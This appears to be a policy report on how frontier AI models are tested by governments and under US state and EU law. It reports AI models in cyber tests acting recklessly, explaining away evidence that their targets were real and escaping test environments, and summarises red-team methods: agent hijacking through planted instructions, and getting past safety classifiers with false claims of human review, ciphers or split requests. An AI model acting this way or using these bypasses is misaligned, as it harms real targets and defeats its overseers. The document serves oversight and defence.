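Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, testers must cut off internet access and check that the environment is sealed. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests.

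The conditions are sensible, but under a mandatory scheme it would be awkward for the company being tested to decide whether its tester met them. A developer that disliked a tester could find fault with the tester's security. A public body could instead set the conditions and inspect every host, including government laboratories. The inspectors would have to be separate from the testers, because otherwise the UK institute, for example, would be approving itself.

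Hosting a test can also be a separate job from writing it, running it and judging the results. A small evaluator with a clever cybersecurity challenge could bring it to an approved site instead of building a secure one. The trade-off is realism, because testers cannot see everything a model would do with an internet connection when it is in a sealed network. The UK institute now plans to justify each connection individually and limit what the model can reach.

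### Six criteria and six tests

The two methods and the incidents suggest six criteria: how severe the harm could be, how secret the necessary knowledge is, how strong the company's conflict of interest is, who has the expertise, how many tests there are, and how dangerous it is to run them. The table rates six tests against these criteria. The ratings are rough judgements, and reasonable people would change some of them.

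| Test | Severity | Secrecy | Conflict of interest | Expertise | Number of tests | Danger of testing | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons uplift | Very high | High for weapons details, otherwise low | High | Government and outside biologists | Low | Leaked answers | Government for classified questions, funded evaluators for the rest |
| Cyberattack | High | Medium | High | Government, companies and security firms | High | Very high | Government or an evaluator it appoints, at an approved site |
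| Jailbreak resistance | Depends on what the safeguard protects | Low | Medium | Widely spread | Very high | Usually low | Company, with outside checks |
| Bias | Medium | Low | Medium | Social scientists and affected groups | High | Low | Independent evaluators |
| Child safety | High | Low | Medium | Child-protection specialists | High | Legal risk and distress to testers | Company, with authorised specialists |
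| Loss of control | Very high | Low, apart from trade secrets | Very high | Mostly the developer | Medium | High | Joint team under a public body |

Testing for bioweapons uplift is the easiest to divide, because the secret part of the work can be separated from the rest. The main drawback is that the two parts are hard to coordinate. An outside team that studies how much a model helps novices may produce results that only a cleared official can interpret, and the official may not be able to tell the team why a result is worrying.

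For cyberattack, the criteria conflict. Many people have the skills, and a larger variety of testers would probably find more, which is a good reason to fund several outside groups, as Thurnherr and colleagues recommend. But every extra host is another place where a model could get out. Testing only at approved sites would keep most of the variety and limit the number of places to secure, though testers might have to wait for a slot.

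A company has to retest for jailbreaks after every change to its safeguards, and no public body could keep up with that. But a successful jailbreak might release information dangerous enough to justify government involvement. A public body could still check samples of the tests and judge the results in the most dangerous subjects. For example, a hired attacker who got an answer about a virus could pass it to a government biologist.

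Bias tests need little secrecy and no sealed laboratory, so Stein and colleagues' method would leave most of them to private evaluators. But the right evaluators are hard to find. A chatbot that treats people fairly in English may insult them in another language, and the people best able to notice may live far from the company and have no contact with it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research that found evaluators from the Global South consistently underrepresented in tests of AI's social impact.

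Different child-safety tests call for different testers. A company can use scenarios from child-protection specialists to check at scale whether its chatbot encourages self-harm or has sexual conversations with a user who appears to be 13. But only testers with legal permission, however skilled or independent others may be, should test whether an image model can produce sexual images of children, because making such images is a crime in many countries, even for a test.

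Tests for loss of control are the hardest to assign. The developer knows the model best and has the most to lose from a bad result. Normally a public body could let the company write the test and then check it, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Without one, officials would struggle to tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or a weak test.

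Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows why outside judgement matters. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic said its first account had relied too much on the models' stated reasoning because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. To its credit, it published the correction, but its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

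For tests that require this much inside knowledge, Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The officials should have the final say on the results, because if the company could veto a finding, the team would have the same conflict of interest as the company alone. The nearest existing arrangement is a private one, in which Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents with broad access to records and to staff, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but any extension requires the company's consent.

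## Testing by government bodies

American and British government testers have no general legal right to examine an unreleased model. They depend on agreements with developers, much as METR does, but they can call on people with security clearances and knowledge of weapons, whom private evaluators would struggle to hire. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was called CAISI until the autumn of 2026 and is now called CAISSI. The British body is UK AISI.

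### How a government test runs

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the renegotiated agreements were "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), which record what each side intends to do and which courts usually cannot enforce.

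Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which are suitable for evaluating capabilities but not for testing safeguards.

Some test questions have to stay secret. If a nuclear weapons designer asks a model about a step in building a bomb, the question may reveal which steps are difficult. The agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments, meaning premises and computers cleared for secret material. This is a practical problem for developers that guard their models closely, because they must either let the government run a copy or find another secure way to connect the model to the classified computers.

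CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who work on AI and national security. These experts regularly give feedback on the tests, and evaluators from their agencies can take part, so CAISI does not need its own specialist for every danger.

After testing, the testers share their findings with the developer, which decides what to fix. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. Another purpose is to give officials a clear understanding of what AI can do and how American models compare with foreign ones. These purposes require different information, since an engineer needs the exact messages that broke a safeguard, while a security official may only need to know that a hostile state could break it.

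By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements in August 2024. The total doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were, since each could be a few days of benchmarks or a month of attacks. The public has seen the results of only some of them.

### What government testers have found

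The most detailed accounts of this work come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both volunteered for it. In September 2025, each company described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in its products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked before they attacked the released product. They found two new conventional security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers got past those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them instead of the user's.

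The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The attack required knowledge of both software security and language models, so a team with only one would probably have missed it. The case also supports continuing to test after release, because early access alone had not exposed the problem.

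From May 2025, UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without refusal training, and the written reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the monitors or changing how it enforced its policies.

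Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI attack its "constitutional classifiers", separate models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers got harmful material through by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. They also disguised requests with ciphers or split them into innocent-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests, was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the safeguard system instead of patching it.

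The companies chose what to publish, and neither fully reported what the testers tried or how many flaws remained. Their accounts are good evidence that government testers can find serious faults that a developer's own staff have missed, but they don't show how often this happens or what happens when a fix is expensive. OpenAI could repair a software flaw in a day, but a developer might have to delay a launch to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself.

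Britain publishes more about trends across companies. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. The models the institute tested in 2025 completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

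That is a large improvement, but seven hours is not long for a determined group. One developer's safeguards are also weak evidence of how good another's are, since the other developer might have spent much less on them.

In April 2026 the British institute published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps needed to take over the whole network in three of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had finished the exercise. However, the network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that the model could take over a weakly defended network, but not how it would perform against a better-defended one, such as a bank's.

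CAISI has also tested models without an agreement with the developer. It could do this with DeepSeek's models because the Chinese company publishes their weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

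Results like these are useful to a company deciding which model to build on, and DeepSeek had no reason to pay for them. The choice of subject was partly political, because CAISI had instructions under the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, but that doesn't make the figures wrong. Anyone with the downloaded model and similar tests can check them, which outsiders can't do for a secret test of an unreleased American model.

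### Staff, money and time

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. UK AISI grew from about two dozen researchers in early 2024 to more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, office space and computing, $10 million would cover 40 people for a year, or 480 person-months of work. Stein and colleagues estimated that deep red-teaming of one model for critical risks would take between 10 and 100 people for a month. If its staff did nothing else, CAISSI could therefore run 48 such exercises a year with teams of 10, or about five with teams of 100. With five developers under agreement, teams of 100 could test about one model from each per year.

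Help from other agencies stretches the budget, but they have shortages too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and shares responsibility for the new testing framework. It has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Its acting director planned to hire about 300 people to fill some of the gaps. The NSA is far larger, but the public doesn't know how many of its staff test AI models.

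CAISSI has also lacked steady leadership. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as director in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned within months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. CAISSI depends on the goodwill of five companies, so it presumably suffers when the person who negotiated with them leaves.

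More funding would not give government testers more time with a model. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A larger team can run more tests in a week, but it cannot learn much about a new kind of model until its staff have had time to invent tests for it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 brought intelligence and security agencies into this arrangement. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, which had announced less than a month earlier that it was the industry's main point of contact with the government on testing.

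Breaking Defense noted that developers cannot decline the NSA's benchmarking. Everything that requires their cooperation is voluntary, however, including early access for up to 30 days.

The order counts the 30 days of government access back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports generally described them as the 30 days before public release. The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give a model to several power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, about two months before the public release. However, the order does not guarantee a gap between the partners' access and the public release.

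Early access to a model is useful for defense as well as testing. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it, provided the bank gets the model before criminals do. The order also created a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. It directed CISA to help groups such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled security tools.

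The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is still more than many testers get, and more than the three weeks that Charnock and colleagues consider too short. But it is a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still take part.

The order states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If the NSA found on day 20 that a model could break into water systems, the framework would give it no power to delay the release, so officials would have to persuade the developer or turn to some other law. The order also brought no new money, since only Congress can provide that.

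One advantage of this voluntary design is that companies have less reason to hide a model from testers who cannot block its release, and they may share more sensitive information. A compulsory scheme could get the same access only if the government knew which models existed and could check that it had received the right version. But the voluntary scheme fails when it matters most if a developer under commercial pressure decides it cannot wait for the tests.

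The agencies finished the framework around the deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. Researchers, legislators and allied governments would have to guess how the policy worked.

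People in the industry worried that companies that had not attended the briefing might not volunteer because they would know too little about what they were joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). A small firm with a strong hacking model, which only the executive order's threshold would catch, might be left out for this reason. Officials nonetheless told the firms at the briefing that they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

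The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret, and probably the exact threshold, but the case for keeping the whole framework secret is weaker. It could publish whom a developer should contact, how long a review normally takes, how officials protect trade secrets and what they do with a worrying result. Publishing these details would not help a hacker or let a company train its model specifically to pass the test.

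### Why the American body has had three names

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The change reflected the new administration's priorities, but testing continued.

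The second change came from a dispute over terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October news reports were calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because of the order.

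For now, the order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), so the centre's new name does not mean that it tests only more advanced systems. The order set no date for agencies to switch, so both the old and new names may appear for a while.

### The halt on publishing

A week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report and described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

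Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote about the halt on 30 June to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he described CAISI as a trusted resource for American AI companies and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. His objection came from within the president's own party and had little to do with slowing AI down. If CAISI stops publishing, American companies lose official evidence that a Chinese competitor's model is less secure.

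The halt seems to have lasted. In November, five months after the order, the AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The agencies had finished the framework by then, which weakened the reported reason for a temporary pause. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

The centre still publishes some information. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how far AI helps people carry out tasks they could not otherwise do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft and invites comments until 22 February 2027. Developers and private evaluators can therefore still learn from the centre's methods, but such a document does not show the public whether a particular model failed.

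Some delay in publishing test results is sensible. If CAISI had described its attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed the flaws, it would have given criminals a working method. Publishing after the fix did little harm and gave other developers of AI agents a reason to check for the same weakness. Officials could make it a general rule to publish once a flaw is fixed, with exceptions for weapons information and for flaws that nobody can fix. In those cases they could still publish the date of the test, the risk it covered and whether the developer acted on the result.

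### Who directs the testers

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

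The AP's November account differs slightly. Two former government officials, who did not want to be named in order to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department about the earlier story, so the exact arrangement remains uncertain. But both accounts, which rely on different sources, describe the centre as answering more directly to the president's staff.

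Critics told the AP that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry, and that politics might enter decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons. They did not point to any finding that had been changed. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring more influence and perhaps more money to the centre, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

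The White House's general reply was that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure that America continued to lead in the technology. The reply shows some interest in the risks but doesn't address the complaint about independence. In September, Trump had also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

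Closer control by the White House would matter less if outsiders could see the test results. UK AISI also belongs to a government department and answers to ministers, who want AI companies to invest in Britain, but it has continued to publish its findings. In 2026 it described how its own test had let AI agents act against real people and organisations. A British minister who wanted to soften a finding would have to explain why a result had disappeared or differed from what other testers saw, whereas officials in Washington could soften one without outsiders noticing.

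### Is government the right tester?

The best reason for government testing is that governments have secret knowledge, but this applies to only a limited set of questions. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, required skill and access to the product, and there is no obvious reason a good private team could not have done the same.

The other main argument is that officials have no commercial stake in a model's success. But governments can have other interests. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and may not welcome a finding that would slow one of them. The NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered, also spies on foreign networks, so it may see a model that is good at breaking into computers as valuable as well as dangerous. No published evidence shows that these interests have affected a test, but because the benchmarks are classified,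 the public would not see such evidence if it existed.

UK AISI's founders wanted government evaluations partly because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on themselves. Outsiders cannot verify an unpublished government test either. The developer can dispute the result in private, but a hospital choosing a model cannot tell whether the government found no problems, found a problem that was then fixed, or did not have time to look.

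Without making every result public, Congress could let its cleared members, or an inspector from outside the White House, read the full results and compare them with what officials told the developer and the public. The inspector would need enough technical help to recognise a weak test. Few people can give that help, and many of them already work for CAISI, the NSA or the companies whose models they would be judging.

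## Company testing required by law, and how governments check it

American and British government testers work by agreement with developers, but California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China impose legal duties on developers. In each place the company tests first, and the governments differ mainly in what they do next. The three American states mainly receive documents. The EU does too, but its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, may also test a model itself. China's internet regulator runs its own test before a company may release a chatbot to the public.

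### Why these laws let the company go first

A developer has complete access to its model from the first day of training. If its staff find that a half-trained model has become good at writing malware, they can change the training the next day. An outside tester has to negotiate for a copy, and usually gets one that is nearly finished.

Companies can also act quickly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in late July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records and reported three incidents before the end of the month. A public body would first have had to obtain the records, find a secure place to keep them and learn how Anthropic's tests worked.

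The third argument is that the leading companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, points out. California therefore trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. One contributor to the report has since gone to work at Anthropic, which the law covers, and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

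The Carnegie report also defends the approach as a way to learn. AI changes so quickly that legislators may fix the wrong rules in place if they act too early, or may act only after a disaster if they wait too long. Company reports give them evidence for writing better laws later. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it only works if the reports are good enough to learn from.

### What the three American states require

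Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires a large frontier developer (one above both the compute and revenue thresholds) to publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and decides whether its protections are good enough. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law, but no clause directly orders a developer to red-team a model.

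The duty to test is therefore about as strong as the company's own promises. A developer that promises a month of bioweapons testing by outside experts and stops after a week has broken the law, while a competitor that promised only a week and completed it has not. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent, if any, to which outside evaluators took part when it releases a new model. The company can publish this on the day of release, so state officials may not see it before customers do. The company also decides, in its framework, how much a model has to change before an update needs a new report.

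Smaller frontier developers are required to disclose much less. The hypothetical start-up from the comparison of schemes, with its very large model and $30 million in revenue, would have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but would not have to report any test results.

A large developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally before release. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot see these summaries. A late amendment exempted them from the public disclosure rules, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

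New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and duties, but some differences in wording may matter. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its risks, while a California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives the state a better argument against a vague framework.

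New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation. Large developers pay for its work and must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, but not testing.

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and check whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and publication. The auditor would therefore have to notice if the company skipped a test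 it had promised, but does not have to attack the model.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them. A bill in the New York State Senate would add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
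|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement in 2027, framework and audit in 2028 |
| Testing duty | Follow the company's own published framework | Same | Same |
| Published at release | Summary of risk assessments, results and outside involvement | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
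| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone would be unlikely to persuade such a company to delay a launch by a week.

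None of the three laws gives state officials a right to test a model. OpenAI supports this. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews", because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems. OpenAI would obviously prefer one government tester to several, but the argument is sound for tests that involve nuclear or biological secrets. Much of what a state might want to check, such as whether a company ran the jailbreak tests it described, needs technical skill but no security clearance, so the argument is weaker there.

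### Can a reader spot a bad test?

A company's report can be accurate and still describe a poor test. In NIST's spoiler pilot, one chatbot looked safer on scripted questions than it did when people attacked it. If its developer had run only the scripted questions and published that score, the report would have been accurate, and it would also have been complete if the developer had promised only scripted questions in its framework.

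A reader can spot some faults from the report alone, such as that it has no section on cyberattack, that the company tested the model only with its safeguards switched on, or that nobody from outside took part. Someone who compares several companies' reports may wonder why one model scored far below similar ones.

A summary will not usually show other faults, such as testers writing poor prompts, giving up early or marking dangerous answers as harmless. The details that might reveal these faults are often ones the company can redact, since all three laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

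A company also can't report what it has failed to notice. An honest report from Anthropic in April 2026 would have left out its January incident, which the company did not find until August, and even a careful reader could not have learned of the incident from that report.

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, in the copy kept by AGORA, that not all developers were voluntarily providing "consistent and sufficient" information. Requiring developers by law to cover listed topics works well when a report is missing a section, but much less well when the test it describes is weak.

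The people who ran such a test are best placed to expose it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on their response. Illinois has similar rules, while New York's law has no whistleblower section. But California removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it. Outside testers hired for red-teaming may therefore have less legal protection for reporting a bad test than the employees who supervised them.

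Officials could learn more by rechecking a sample of the original records. Suppose a company logs 1,000 attacks and its graders wrongly mark 5% of the replies as safe. An official who regrades 60 replies chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 60). This would take somebody who knows the subject perhaps a few days. It would make careless grading risky for the company, but it would not reveal attacks that the company never tried.

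No state law provides for this kind of check. From 2028 an Illinois auditor could perhaps do it, since the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the statute requires the auditor to assess only whether the company complied with its rules, not whether its tests were any good. Even the state may see only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The states would also need people who can judge the reports they receive. California and Illinois send the reports to their emergency management agencies, which usually deal with fires, floods and storms. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of running their laws, which could pay for some specialists. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

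### The European duty to attack the model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more direct than the American laws. Regardless of its own policies, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

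The article gives little detail on what counts as a good test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The American states' definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent to harmful manipulation.

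Under the code, testers should try hard to draw out what a model can do, for example by using versions with few safeguards. Signatories should also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model that closely resembles one already shown to be safe. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model at about the time they release it.

The code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance with Article 55 in another way. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. So the AI Office, much like an official in California, usually reads what a company has written about its own tests, though it gets a fuller document and has a more precise standard to judge it by.

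### When the AI Office may test a model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out two situations in which the AI Office may evaluate a model. The office may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

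Suppose a developer reports that its new model is no help in attacking power grids, but supports this with a single score. The case might go as follows:

1. The AI Office asks about the score in an informal "technical compliance dialogue", which it describes as its first tool of choice.
2. If the answers are vague, it sends a formal request for the test records under Article 91.
3. If the records do not settle the matter, it consults the AI Board and the Commission requests access to the model. The request must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
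4. The office's own staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, attack the model.

The Commission may ask for access through an API, the interface that software uses to send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API alone would give testers black-box access. The quoted phrase seems broad enough to include white-box access too, but it does not mention model weights, and a developer that wanted to protect its weights would probably dispute this reading.

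Under the American arrangements, the government tests what a developer agrees to share, whereas a provider that refuses the Commission under Article 92 risks a fine. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

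The power is still a poor substitute for routine testing. Article 92 does not reserve time for government testers before a release. The steps leading to an evaluation could take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The power probably works best as a threat, since a company has a reason to test properly if it knows an official might rerun its tests.

The threat's credibility depends partly on staffing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the AI Office on model testing. But the panel is an advisory body, not a permanent red team. By Stein and colleagues' staffing estimates, even 20 members working full-time could carry out between two and 24 deep red-teaming exercises a year.

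### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

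The Commission's language soon became sharper. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had first reviewed documents the two companies volunteered and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

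That judgement is among the better evidence on company reports, because it comes from a regulator with a practical need for the information. Anthropic had published a fairly detailed account of its incidents, including a later correction that made the company look worse. But the finding is limited, since a document may be insufficient because it conceals a bad test or only because its author was not answering the regulator's questions.

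In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. That the Commission was asking such basic questions months after the break-ins suggests that the companies' earlier documents had left large gaps.

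By 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin as early as December. All the steps known so far involve asking for information, and the AI Office does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92.

The incidents are also an awkward first case because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the doubt as being about models that escape from a testing environment. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the law doesn't cover an accident during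 an internal test of an unreleased model.

The Commission can respond that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it can at least argue that a supposedly sealed test is no longer a laboratory exercise once it reaches a real company's servers. If the model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, the provider also had to assess its risks, and the incident is evidence of how well it did so. Euractiv reported that OpenAI itself notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. California, however, decided that the same event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

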